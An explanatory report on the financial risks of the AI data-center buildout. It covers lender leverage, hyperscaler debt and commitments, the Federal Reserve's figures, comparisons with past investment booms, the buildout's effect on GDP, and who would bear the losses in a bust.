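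Furman also thinks the people and institutions that would absorb the losses are stronger now. Household debt has fallen from a peak of about 98 percent of GDP in 2008 to 66 percent, and households spend 11 percent of their income on debt payments, down from 16 percent. More of them are falling behind on loans than a few years ago, but he points out that pandemic payments had made delinquencies unusually low and that the rate is now about normal. Regulators have made banks hold more capital, and people who lived through 2008 are more careful. He adds that much of the buildout rests on real growth in revenue, and that companies have paid for most of it with cash and shares.

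The Fed's Financial Stability Report of 13 November supports much of this. According to Fan's summary, household debt relative to GDP is below its historical median, and banks report capital close to record levels. But delinquencies on car loans are still well above their median, and banks have large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term interest rates rose. Furman concedes that business debt and share valuations are higher than in 2007. The largest banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in AI finance, according to EconoTimes, though part of that is to large technology firms with plenty of income.

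### Why leverage matters so much

Furman's most important comparison is between the firms that held risky mortgage assets before 2008 and the funds that hold many risky loans today. The earlier firms had leverage of 30 to 40 times or more. Much of today's private credit comes from business development companies, which are US investment funds, often open to the public, that lend to private companies. Two of the big ones, Ares Capital and Blackstone Private Credit Fund, have about one dollar of debt for every dollar of equity.

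A fund with $1 of debt and $1 of equity owns $2 of assets. If the assets lose 10 percent, or 20 cents, the fund still owes the full dollar, so the owners' equity falls by 20 percent. A firm with $30 of debt and $1 of equity owns $31 of assets, and the same 10 percent loss comes to $3.10, more than three times the owners' equity. A loss wipes out the owners once it reaches equity's share of total assets, which for this firm is 1/31, or about 3.2 percent.

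| | $1 of debt per $1 of equity | $30 of debt per $1 of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $2 | $31 |
| Equity lost if assets fall by 1 percent | 2 percent | 31 percent |
| Equity lost if assets fall by 10 percent | 20 percent | All of it, and lenders lose $2.10 |
| Fall in assets that wipes out the equity | 50 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Share of assets to sell after a 1 percent fall to get back to the old ratio | 1 percent | 30 percent |

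The last row shows how a small loss at one firm spreads to others. After a 1 percent fall, the highly leveraged firm has only 69 cents of equity left. At 30 to 1, that can support about $21.40 of assets. The firm has $30.69, so it has to sell more than $9 worth. Those sales push prices down, which forces other firms that own the same assets to sell as well. After the same 1 percent fall, the fund with equal debt and equity has to sell only about two cents' worth.

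In the previous section's invented data center example, the lender seized the building, sold it in a weak market and lost $2 billion of its $8 billion loan, or 25 percent. If a business development company had put all its money into loans that went this badly, it would lose half its equity but could still repay everyone it had borrowed from. A firm with 30 to 1 leverage would fail if such loans made up 13 percent of its assets.

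The same arithmetic applies to another common worry, that banks lend to the private lenders. If a bank lends to a fund with equal debt and equity and has first claim on the fund's loans, it should lose nothing until those loans have lost half their value.

Leverage does the most damage when the borrowed money is short-term, as it was before 2008, when firms funded long mortgages with loans they had to renew every day. Maturities at business development companies are more closely matched, Furman writes, so the funds don't have to repay most of their own borrowing long before the loans they make come due.

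But business development companies are only one kind of lender. Fan reports that the Fed found hedge funds had more leverage than at any time since its data began in 2013, mostly at a small number of funds. Barr's fear of forced selling applies to those funds. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, most private lenders probably do have less leverage than banks, but some may have loosened their standards as the business grew, and some lend to such a narrow range of borrowers that many of their loans could default together. A fund like that could closely resemble the one in the example.

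### Where lenders are still relaxed

Furman's evidence of nervousness is mostly about the weakest borrowers, who are not the main borrowers. Technology companies with investment-grade ratings, meaning that rating agencies consider a default unlikely, have issued most of the debt for advanced computing. Lenders to investment-grade companies as a whole don't seem very nervous. According to Fan's summary, the extra interest that corporate bonds pay over Treasuries is still below its long-run median, and for investment-grade bonds it has barely moved since the Fed's previous report.

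If crises begin with assets that people wrongly think are safe, one is unlikely to begin with CoreWeave's bonds. It is more likely to begin with the debt of the highly rated companies, or of projects that rely on those companies' guarantees to borrow, such as Hyperion's A+ bonds. Investors saw some risk in Hyperion, as the extra 2¼ points of interest show, but they accepted a far lower rate than CoreWeave's lenders now demand.

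Lenders may be right to be relaxed about this debt. Meta has a large advertising business to pay from, whereas a AAA mortgage bond had only the mortgages. Furman's case here depends on Williams's argument that investors are calm about the biggest borrowers because those borrowers earn so much. That confidence is dangerous only if the earnings stop being enough to cover the debt. The funds that own most of the Hyperion bonds also borrow little themselves, so even a bad surprise would probably not set off the kind of selling that followed the mortgage losses.

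### Capital spending is catching up with cash

The earnings are already under strain, by Furman's own figures. In 2024 the five biggest AI spenders put about half of the cash their businesses generated into capital spending. Over the last four quarters they put in 95 percent. Borrowing funded about 9 percent of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. Their cash would just about cover the capital spending, but they also need cash for other things, such as dividends and stakes in AI developers, so they borrow.

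A company that generates $100 billion in cash and spends $50 billion on data centers can double that spending without borrowing. If it already spends $95 billion, it has almost no room to spend more. If it then raises capital spending by 20 percent, to $114 billion, while its cash grows by 10 percent, to $110 billion, it is $4 billion short before paying a dividend. From then on, it has to borrow or issue shares to fund any growth in spending beyond the growth in cash.

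Capital spending is easier to cut than interest, though, which gives the large companies an option that a homeowner with a big mortgage didn't have in 2008. If they stopped building tomorrow, most of that 95 percent would become available to pay lenders. How much they could actually free up depends on their existing commitments to lease and buy, which the Fed puts at more than $3 trillion.

Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing between January and October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Fan. Such debt rose from under 6 percent to about 31 percent of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies. The Fed's report noted that strong cash flow had kept the hyperscalers from needing more debt, at least until this year. In the conversation that Krugman published, the economist Jared Bernstein said leverage was not yet a big part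 of the worry when he and a colleague first warned of an AI bubble in October 2025, but a year later he had added it to his concerns.

Basis Point Insight's *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?* cites a well-known paper which found that many share-price bubbles since the Second World War ended without a financial crisis. The more worrying bubbles are those in which investors buy shares with borrowed money, as in the 1920s. In 2024 the AI boom was fairly clearly of the harmless kind. It has since moved some way toward the debt-fuelled kind, though a company that borrows to build is still in a different position from a speculator who borrows to buy shares.

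The European Central Bank is less reassured than Furman. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the ECB sees parallels with both bubbles in AI's "rapid shift" to debt and counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the big technology companies' books. Furman agrees that the risks are growing, and for the same reason, but he calls them relatively small. They differ mainly over how much the comparison with 2007 proves. Borrowing is growing at what looks like a similar speed, but many of the lenders have different leverage.

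### Can nervous lenders do harm?

If lenders become nervous enough to stop lending, they can ruin a borrower that has never missed a payment, because companies often repay an old loan by taking out a new one. Suppose a neocloud has a five-year loan of $1 billion at 8 percent. It earns $120 million a year after running costs, which easily covers the $80 million of interest. When the loan comes due, it needs $1 billion that it doesn't have, and new lenders want 15 percent. The interest would now be $150 million, which is more than the company earns. It defaults because lenders have changed their view of it, even though its business is as good as it was the year before.

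Something like this may have started. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, reported for Axios in October that Wall Street appeared to be reaching its limit on AI. According to Parekh, companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June and only $23 billion in September. Parekh also relays a data-center executive's remark that financing a data center had become much harder. Monthly figures vary a lot, since one giant bond sale can make a month look busy, but an 80 percent drop is still large.

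Lenders' nervousness is also recent. CoreWeave's bond yield was about 10 percent as late as July, according to a report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). A high yield today protects investors who buy the bond now, but not those who bought it at full price in the summer and still collect the original, lower interest. Much of the existing debt dates from before lenders became so wary, so the argument that nervous lenders are safe lenders applies more to new loans than to old ones.

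The effect of lenders' caution depends on which loans they refuse. Turning down a project that has only been announced helps both the builder and the lenders, because the data center never becomes one of Daly's stranded assets and total debt stays smaller. Refusing to renew a loan on a finished building is harsher, since the building already exists and someone has to take the loss. Projects under construction are in the worst position. A half-built data center earns no rent, and its existing lenders can lose most of their money if nobody will pay for the rest.

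Furman's points about leverage and matched funding are mostly about the safety of lenders. A fund that doesn't have to repay its own debt for five years can wait for a troubled borrower to recover, but it can also demand repayment when the loan comes due. Matched funding lowers the chance of a panic among lenders but doesn't commit them to keep lending to the borrower. This is consistent with Furman's claim, which allows for many defaults as long as they don't bring down the lenders too.

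The harm would spread further if lenders turned away borrowers who had nothing to do with AI. Hanson notes that in a credit bust, lenders' own limits tighten and they can supply less credit, however good the applicants are. Business development companies show early signs of this kind of pressure. According to Fan, they have continued to cap investor withdrawals, and more money is still flowing out than in. The caps spare a fund from having to sell its loans at any price. But withdrawals still leave the fund with less to lend when its existing loans come due, and many of its borrowers are ordinary private companies with no data centers.

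Lenders might also all turn nervous on the same day. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, is much more pessimistic than Furman, and the article's summary is "Different deals, same customer." A fund may have spread its money across ten data centers in ten states and still depend on the revenue of one or two AI developers. Bad news about one of those developers could lead lenders to refuse credit to all ten data centers at once.

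How fast any of this could happen depends partly on when the debts come due. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, so the joint venture would not have to find new lenders if investors were frightened for a year or two. But in 2025 CoreWeave had to repay or refinance nearly a third of its debt within a year.

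## How large the buildout is beside the economy and past booms

People who argue over whether AI is too big to fail use very different figures for its size. Four technology companies plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026, five have future commitments of more than $3 trillion, and one projection for the whole buildout through 2032 is more than $10 trillion. These figures cover different companies and numbers of years. Converting them to yearly amounts removes much of the gap.

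### Spending plans and future commitments

Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Microsoft about $170 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total up to about $740 billion, roughly 80 percent more than the $410 billion or so that Tom's Hardware reported for the four companies in 2025.

Capital spending is an imperfect measure of the buildout. It includes purchases unrelated to AI and leaves out computing capacity that companies lease, according to a July staff note from the Federal Reserve (2026). Amazon's total, for example, includes warehouses, and if Meta rents a data center, the cost of the building is counted in the landlord's spending. Totals for the same year can also differ. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) gives $380 billion for the five largest US technology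 firms in 2025, less than the Tom's Hardware figure for four.

Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what the companies expect. In their model, the investment projected through 2027 is consistent with a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They write that the firms risk bankruptcy if expected profits don't grow to match the spending.

The $3 trillion figure comes from Bloomberg, which at the end of October added up the future commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI*, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has more than $800 billion, a little under half of it for data-center leases that have not started. Bloomberg's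 similar count in July came to about $2.4 trillion but left out Oracle, so some of the increase comes from adding that company.

Some of the money has little to do with data centers, such as Meta's spending on consumer gadgets and the content that Alphabet and Amazon license. On the other hand, the count leaves out existing leases and debt, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The companies also report their commitments in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. (The Fed's figure of more than $3 trillion, for seven companies, is a separate estimate.)

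The $3 trillion in commitments equals about 9 percent of US GDP, which is about $34 trillion, but GDP is one year's output and some of the leases run for 30 years. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 30 years adds as much to the total as a $30 billion chip order due next summer, although the chip order takes 30 times as much cash in its first year. Adding the commitments to the yearly spending plans would count some money twice. An order for chips to arrive in 2027 is already among the commitments, and it will appear in capital spending when the chips arrive.

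The count is more useful for judging how much a company could save by changing its plans. Daly took comfort from projects that had only been announced, but the count covers obligations that companies have disclosed in their financial reports, and these have grown quickly.

### Yearly spending as a share of GDP

It is fairer to compare one year's spending with one year's output. The four companies' $740 billion is about 2.2 percent of US GDP, but they also build abroad, and a data center in Ireland adds to Irish investment rather than American investment. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports an estimate from the research firm TS Lombard that allows for this. The firm expected global spending on AI infrastructure to reach about $800 billion in 2026, with more than 80 percent of it in the United States. That US share would equal roughly 2 percent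 of US GDP.

Researchers can also measure the buildout from national statistics instead of the companies' accounts. The research group Epoch AI adds up data-center construction, networking equipment and the amount by which spending on computers exceeds its earlier trend. Furman counts all US spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them, which comes to about $840 billion a year, or 2½ percent of GDP. But businesses bought plenty of computers before the AI boom, and spending above the 2015–2022 trend was only 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

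Furman's larger figure is better for comparing the buildout with past booms, and his smaller one is a better guide to how much demand would disappear if spending went back to normal.

### Housing, telecom and railroads

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compares the data-center buildout with the housing boom, which peaked at 6.6 percent of GDP in 2005. In a research note that Reuters quoted in August, he wrote that the buildout was still less than half that size but was growing faster, relative to GDP, than housing did before the financial crisis.

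Marcuard Family Office, a wealth manager, reports more of Apollo's figures. The table compares them with Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for the whole AI buildout, from Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*.

| | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Telecom and fiber investment, 2000 peak | 1.2 percent |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2025 | 1.4 percent |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 forecast | 2.4 percent |
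| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2027–2029 forecast | 3 percent a year |
| Whole AI buildout, 2025–2032 projection | 3.63 percent a year |
| Housing investment, 2005 peak | 6.6 percent |

The comparison with housing understates the AI boom, because housing investment normally runs at 4 to 5 percent of GDP and the housing boom added roughly two points to that. Furman expects above-trend data-center spending to reach 1.6 percent of GDP by the end of 2026, which is close to what the housing boom added.

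Buyers paid for most of those houses with mortgages, which lenders packaged into the securities that Furman blames for the crisis. GDP fell by about 4 percent in the recession that followed, and unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009. Housing investment fell far below its normal level, to about 2.5 percent of GDP, because the country already had too many houses. If companies find that they have built too many data centers, they may likewise spend less than the old trend for several years while they use up the extra capacity.

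The telecom boom of the late 1990s was smaller and did much less damage. Companies laid fiber-optic cable across the country for internet traffic they expected within a few years. They raised the money by selling bonds and shares, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent to their own customers, much as AI suppliers do now. Traffic grew more slowly than hoped, and many of the companies went bankrupt. WorldCom's failure in 2002 was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Share prices had also collapsed, and the economy went into recession in 2001, but GDP barely fell and unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent. Shareholders and bondholders lost heavily, but the banking system kept working.

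According to Fan, the Fed's November report made the same comparison and concluded that investment in this cycle might soon outpace the 1990s telecom boom. Furman thinks it already has, and Apollo's figures put this year's spending at twice the telecom peak. The estimates probably differ because they count different things. For example, a total for all computers and communications equipment includes office laptops.

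Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which would make it larger relative to the economy than the railroad, highway or telecom booms. In an earlier estimate, which Columbia Business School describes, he expected an average of about 2.8 percent of GDP a year, already more than the railroads at their peak. The newer average of 3.63 percent depends on a lot of building that hasn't happened yet. If the first two years average about 2.5 percent or less, the other six have to average about 4 percent or more. That would be well above Apollo's forecast for the hyperscalers, although Van Nieuwerburgh's projection covers more than those companies.

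The ranking against the railroads is also uncertain, because official US GDP figures begin in 1929 and historians have to reconstruct the size of the 19th-century economy. The writer Derek Thompson says AI is on track to exceed every major technology since the railroads, a comparison that leaves out the railroads themselves.

American railroads depended heavily on European money, and a Fortune article on the 1873 crash (2026) describes how that money became scarce. The Franco-Prussian War, which began in 1870, disrupted Europe's capital markets for two years, and political scandals had given American railroads a bad name. Big investors such as the Rothschilds would underwrite railroad bonds only if the US government guaranteed them, and Congress would never have agreed. The banker Jay Cooke was trying to raise money for the Northern Pacific Railway in these conditions, and his bank failed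 in September 1873. The panic that followed closed the New York Stock Exchange for ten days, and the economy did not start growing again until 1879. The historian Richard White, whom Thompson quotes, wrote that the transcontinental railroads left "a legacy of bankruptcies, two depressions, environmental harm, financial crises, and social upheaval".

The railroad and telecom booms also left useful infrastructure. The track still ran from coast to coast after its builders had gone bankrupt, and much of the telecom companies' fiber later carried the traffic they had expected. An abandoned data center would leave a building and a power connection that someone could use years later, but most of its chips would be out of date by then.

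The damage from these busts was not strictly proportional to the size of the booms. Many companies went bankrupt after both the telecom and railroad booms, but the railroad losses in 1873 also brought down an important bank and set off a panic.

### How much growth depends on the buildout

Furman is also the source of one of the best-known figures for America's dependence on AI. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). Furman thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. He therefore thought many readers were probably wrong to conclude from his figure that the economy would hardly have grown without AI.

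Imports can also make computer spending appear to contribute more to GDP growth than it does. Suppose GDP grows by $100 billion in a year when companies increase their spending on computers by $92 billion. That spending appears to account for 92 percent of the growth. But if $69 billion of the increase went to imported computers, American producers supplied only $23 billion of it. The national accounts include an imported computer in investment and then subtract it as an import, so buying it adds nothing to GDP.

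The forecasting firm Pantheon had a much lower estimate for 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Pantheon estimated that growth averaged 2.5 percent over the first three quarters and that AI-related sectors contributed 0.3 percentage points of it. That is about an eighth of the total.

In November 2026 Furman tried a better method, using FRB/US, the model the Fed's staff has used for forecasts since 1996. It has 284 equations describing households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and the public can download it. Furman added the above-trend spending on data centers to the model and compared the result with the model's result without it.

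He assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went to imports, whose share is about 90 percent for computers but 10 percent for construction. The extra spending was 1.3 percent of GDP, so about 1 percent of GDP went abroad and only 0.3 percent to American producers. He also assumed that the Fed would react as it usually does. The economy was already near full employment and inflation was above the Fed's target, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and held back industries such as housing.

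| Case | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, by the third quarter of 2026 | +0.3 percent | –0.1 points |
| Buildout and the rise in AI shares, so far | +0.6 percent | –0.3 points |
| Buildout alone by the end of 2028, if extra spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP | +0.45 percent | –0.25 points |
| Buildout alone by the end of 2028, if it keeps growing by 0.5 percent of GDP a year | +0.7 percent | –0.35 points |

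These numbers are small for one of the largest investment booms in peacetime American history. In the model, if the buildout stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year (about 1.5 percent instead of 2 percent, for example) and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

Van Nieuwerburgh is much more worried and has said that the United States would be in recession without data centers, according to Columbia Business School. Part of the rest of the economy looks weak. In Furman's figures, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent over the past year, and factory building fell by 22 percent. If the boom's effect on interest rates caused much of this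 weakness, the end of the boom would help those industries recover, but if they are weak for other reasons, nothing would be ready to replace the lost spending.

Furman's result depends a lot on his import assumption. If companies imported only half of the equipment, the share going to American producers would double, to 0.65 percent of GDP. But he thinks the trade data point to even more imports than he assumed, which would make the effect smaller. A more serious weakness is that the model treats a bust as the boom in reverse, only faster. But in the housing bust after 2005, building fell well below where it had started, and the losses damaged lenders.

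The economy depends on the use of AI as well as on the construction. Fed staff found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI had so far affected productivity and employment only slightly, and that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent rise in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. But they completed most of the analysis in June, and AI use was growing fast, so the economy may already depend on it more than they found.

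### If AI shares fell

About half of the boost in Furman's model comes from the stock market, where the gains have been concentrated. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

Economists call the influence of share prices on household spending a wealth effect. Furman studied it in the third post of his series. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, he summarizes his conclusion that households would probably not make huge cuts after a fall in share prices, because they hadn't raised their spending by much as the market went up.

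Bivens estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce consumption by about $200 billion, or two cents for every dollar lost. That is 0.65 percent of GDP, which would slow growth noticeably but probably not cause a recession by itself. Bivens thinks changes in housing wealth have a stronger effect on spending. A house is often the main asset of a family with modest savings, while rich households own most of the shares and can lose a lot of money without changing how they live.

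This argument's weak point is that rich households also do much of the country's spending. Pantheon suggested in February that these households' stock market gains might be supporting consumption. People can also react to the news, not just to their own losses. A worker who owns no shares may put off buying a car if a crash makes layoffs seem more likely, and estimates based on cents of spending per dollar of wealth can leave that out.

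### A more volatile economy

Muñoz Henao and Sly (2026), economists at Schmid's bank, study a slower effect of AI's growth in *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?* They ask whether AI is moving the American economy toward industries and jobs that have always had larger ups and downs. The paper came out in August, the same month as Schmid's remark.

They first used an index from the AI company Anthropic to sort 739 occupations by whether people in them use AI, then looked at employment in those occupations from 1997 to 2024. Employment fluctuated about 15 to 22 percent more, depending on the measure, in the occupations that now use AI. Unemployed people also found work in those occupations about 15 percent faster, and workers who left such jobs were two-thirds as likely to drop out of the labor force. Jobs in these occupations were therefore less stable, but workers who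 lost them could find new ones more easily. Most of the data come from before generative AI, so they show which jobs AI has entered, not how it has changed them.

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the authors use a formula that earlier economists developed:

σ_Y = ((1 + ψ) / α) × √( Σ (S_i / Y)² × σ_i² )

Here σ_Y is the volatility of the economy's output, S_i / Y is the sales of industry i relative to GDP, and σ_i is how much that industry's productivity growth usually varies. ψ is how readily the amount people work responds to changes in the economy, and α is the share of national income that goes to workers. An industry has more weight in this formula if it is large or erratic. Because the formula squares the industry's size, an erratic industry's weight increases quickly as it grows.

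The main AI-producing industry in the paper is information and data processing, which is more than three times as volatile as the median industry. Its sales reached about 3 percent of GDP in 2024, up 0.77 percentage points since 2019. Its size relative to GDP thus grew by about a third, which raises its contribution to the sum under the square root by about 80 percent. The industry still accounts for only 12.2 percent of the economy's underlying volatility, so the total changes much less. Muñoz Henao and Sly find that the growth of AI production raised the volatility of US output by 2.8 percent between 2019 and 2024.

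This is about 3.5 times the effect of the late-1990s information technology boom, but still small. If economic growth typically strayed from its average by 2 percentage points before, it would now stray by about 2.06. The growth of the oil and gas industry in the late 1970s had an effect about four times as large as the current one, and the authors call the change "relatively modest from a historical perspective". In an interview that Ryser reported in August in *AI Exacerbates Job, GDP Volatility*, Sly put more stress on the possibility of sharper, less predictable swings in the future, which policymakers would find harder to smooth out.

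The effect could grow. ψ may rise if AI spreads through jobs that people enter and leave easily, and α, workers' share of income, has been falling. Either change would magnify every industry's shocks. But the paper does not forecast an AI bust. Its data end in 2024, before most of the current spending, and the authors deliberately leave out swings that come from adding or cutting capital, including the data-center construction cycle. They also don't study debt.

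### Why a recession would not by itself call for a rescue

A government can soften a recession without saving the companies that caused it. In 2001 the Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent, and Congress sent out tax rebates. The government let WorldCom go bankrupt the next year, and the company's customers could still make phone calls while a court dealt with its debts. Lower interest rates and unemployment benefits help laid-off construction workers whether or not their old employers survive.

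Keeping the buildout going would also be an expensive way to protect American jobs. If Furman is right about imports, roughly 75 cents of every extra dollar spent goes abroad, much of it to chip and computer factories in Asia. The same dollar would support more work at home if the government spent it on roads or gave it to households.

The case for rescuing a company is stronger when its failure would do harm that rate cuts and benefits can't repair, such as cutting off a service that hospitals or the military could not quickly replace. The size of a company's capital spending is a poor guide to whether its failure would do such harm.

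## Who would bear the losses

The harm from an AI bust would depend on who bore the losses and whether they could afford them. The Federal Reserve tried to trace this in the 13 November 2026 edition of its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report, which has a new section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*, points out that none of the five previous editions had such a section.

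The BIS had covered the same subject about two weeks earlier in its Bulletin 140, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026). Eren observes that spending on AI infrastructure is growing fast, and that a rising share of the money comes from long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements, which commit a company to future payments that it doesn't record as debt.

### What the Fed's figures measure

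| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than $680 billion | AI-related debt issued in 2026 up to October (all of 2023: $130 billion) |
| About 31 percent | AI's share of bond issues by investment-grade nonfinancial companies in 2026 (2023: under 6 percent) |
| More than $1.1 trillion | AI-related debt outstanding in public markets in October 2026 |
| More than $800 billion | All debt on the balance sheets of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
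| More than $1 trillion | Leases that these seven companies have signed but that haven't started |
| More than $2 trillion | The seven companies' take-or-pay contracts and guarantees |
| Close to $1 trillion | The largest US banks' exposure to companies involved in AI finance |

Several of these figures overlap. Companies borrowed the $680 billion over about ten months, and the $1.1 trillion is what borrowers owed at the end of that time. Most of the new debt is presumably still outstanding, so the $1.1 trillion already includes it.

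The $800 billion includes debt that has nothing to do with AI. Broadcom, for example, borrowed heavily to buy the software company VMware. (Accounts also differ on when the seven companies passed this mark. EconoTimes says they had done so by the middle of the year, but Barr said in November that he expected it by the end of the year.)

The $680 billion leaves out some private loans. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed counted public deals and sales under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions buy and trade bonds not registered with the regulator. It did not count Section 4(a)(2) placements, in which a company borrows directly from a small number of investors. The $599 billion in the article's title is a separate market estimate for the same year, based on a different definition of AI debt.

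### Why the $3 trillion is not debt

The seven companies' leases, contracts and guarantees total more than $3 trillion, nearly four times their debt. The Fed warns that the two amounts are "not directly comparable", so they can't simply be added together.

A company that borrows $11.5 billion at 6 percent interest and repays it over 20 years pays about $1 billion a year, or $20 billion in all. It records a debt of only $11.5 billion, because the other $8.5 billion is future interest. If the company instead signs a 20-year lease at $1 billion a year, its payments are the same, but the lease adds the full $20 billion to the Fed's total. The Fed doesn't discount later payments, so it counts a dollar due in 2045 the same as a dollar due next month.

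The $3 trillion is also a maximum. It includes the most that guarantors could owe, though they pay only if something goes wrong. And a company that has promised to buy something will normally get it. If Microsoft orders $10 billion of chips and a drop in demand for AI leaves them worth $6 billion to Microsoft, it loses $4 billion.

In *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026), the small advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion as of about 30 June. Leases that hadn't started made up $1.14 trillion of this, and Microsoft had the most, at $329 billion. Purchase and supply contracts came to $1.93 trillion, including $707 billion at Alphabet for supplies, energy and content. Guarantees for other companies were only $115 billion, or about 4 percent of the total.

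The largest guarantee came later. On 17 August Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that SB Energy is developing and where OpenAI will pay rent. Nvidia has to pay if a tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments and doesn't make them up. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years. Adding it to the other guarantees brings them to $220 billion, about 7 percent of the total. (The Information's higher figure of $164.5 billion for Nvidia's support to neoclouds also includes promises to buy computing capacity.)

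Most of the $3 trillion is the companies' own leases and orders, and only a small part is promises to rescue someone else's project. But other companies borrow against those leases and orders, and the Fed is concerned about these connections. It writes that the largest technology companies "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn" that starts at weaker firms.

Adding the commitments to the debt can also count the same building more than once. At Hyperion, the bonds count as debt, the Meta rent that pays the bondholders counts as a lease commitment, and Meta's promise about the building's value counts as a guarantee.

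### What would happen if Meta left Hyperion

Meta owns only 20 percent of the Hyperion joint venture, and Blue Owl owns the rest. According to Insurance Journal (2026), private investors and companies in the industry own most of the equity in such vehicles, while the hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and commits to long leases or to buying computing capacity.

Meta can leave the campus when any of its four-year leases ends, but it has guaranteed that the campus will be worth a minimum amount. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Meta could owe up to $28 billion under this guarantee, slightly more than the $27 billion the venture borrowed. The bondholders are therefore relying on Meta for nearly all their money whether it stays or leaves. Meta records no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable.

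Suppose Meta leaves when its first lease ends in 2033. The venture still owes $24 billion, and the guaranteed minimum is also $24 billion. (Both dollar amounts are invented.) The table shows what each party would get at three sale prices.

| The campus sells for | Meta pays under the guarantee | Bondholders receive | Left for Blue Owl and Meta as owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | $6 billion |
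| $15 billion | $9 billion | $24 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $19 billion | $24 billion | Nothing |

The bondholders get all their money in each case. If the campus sells for less than the debt, Blue Owl's investors lose their stake, and Meta's shareholders lose Meta's stake and the guarantee payment. The $19 billion payment would be painful, but it is only about an eighth of what Meta plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. A low sale price is also more likely when Meta would want to leave, because if demand for AI fell, other possible tenants would need less space too.

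The bondholders would lose money permanently only if Meta couldn't or wouldn't pay, but their bonds could lose value long before that. If investors wanted a yield of 8.58 percent instead of 6.58 percent, an ordinary 20-year bond paying 6.58 percent would fall in price by about 19 percent. A mutual fund that holds the bonds would have to value them at the lower price immediately, so savers who sold their shares in the fund that week would take a loss even if Meta never missed a payment.

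### Who loses first

Shareholders would lose first, and by far the most. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at Chicago Booth, ran a stress test that assumed AI-linked shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, though he doesn't predict that they will. He estimated that lenders would permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion, roughly a hundredth as much. Lenders would lose less because a company can still pay all its bills after its share price halves, and a data center with a healthy tenant can keep up its loan payments through a stock market crash.

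He also mapped where the debt is:

| Type of debt | Estimated amount | What mainly pays it back |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520 billion | The company's earnings from all its businesses |
| Loans for data centers and other projects | $250 billion | Rent and other payments from tenants |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Payments from the assets behind them |
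| Private credit | $200 billion | Depends on the deal |
| Neoclouds' loans against chips and other assets | $35 billion | The neocloud's customers, or a sale of the chips |

These amounts total a little over $1 trillion, so the estimated losses are about 6 to 13 percent of the debt. The losses would fall unevenly across the categories in the table. Bond funds, insurers and pension funds hold the hyperscalers' bonds, which are the largest and safest category. According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds (which buy the bonds of weaker companies), life insurers, business development companies and other private-debt funds hold the riskier debt.

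Lenders to the same project can also face very different risks. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special purpose vehicle to raise $35 billion for computing capacity for Anthropic. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover any shortfall, but Hepp explains that only the senior lenders have a claim on that promise, while the junior lenders have a claim on the chips.

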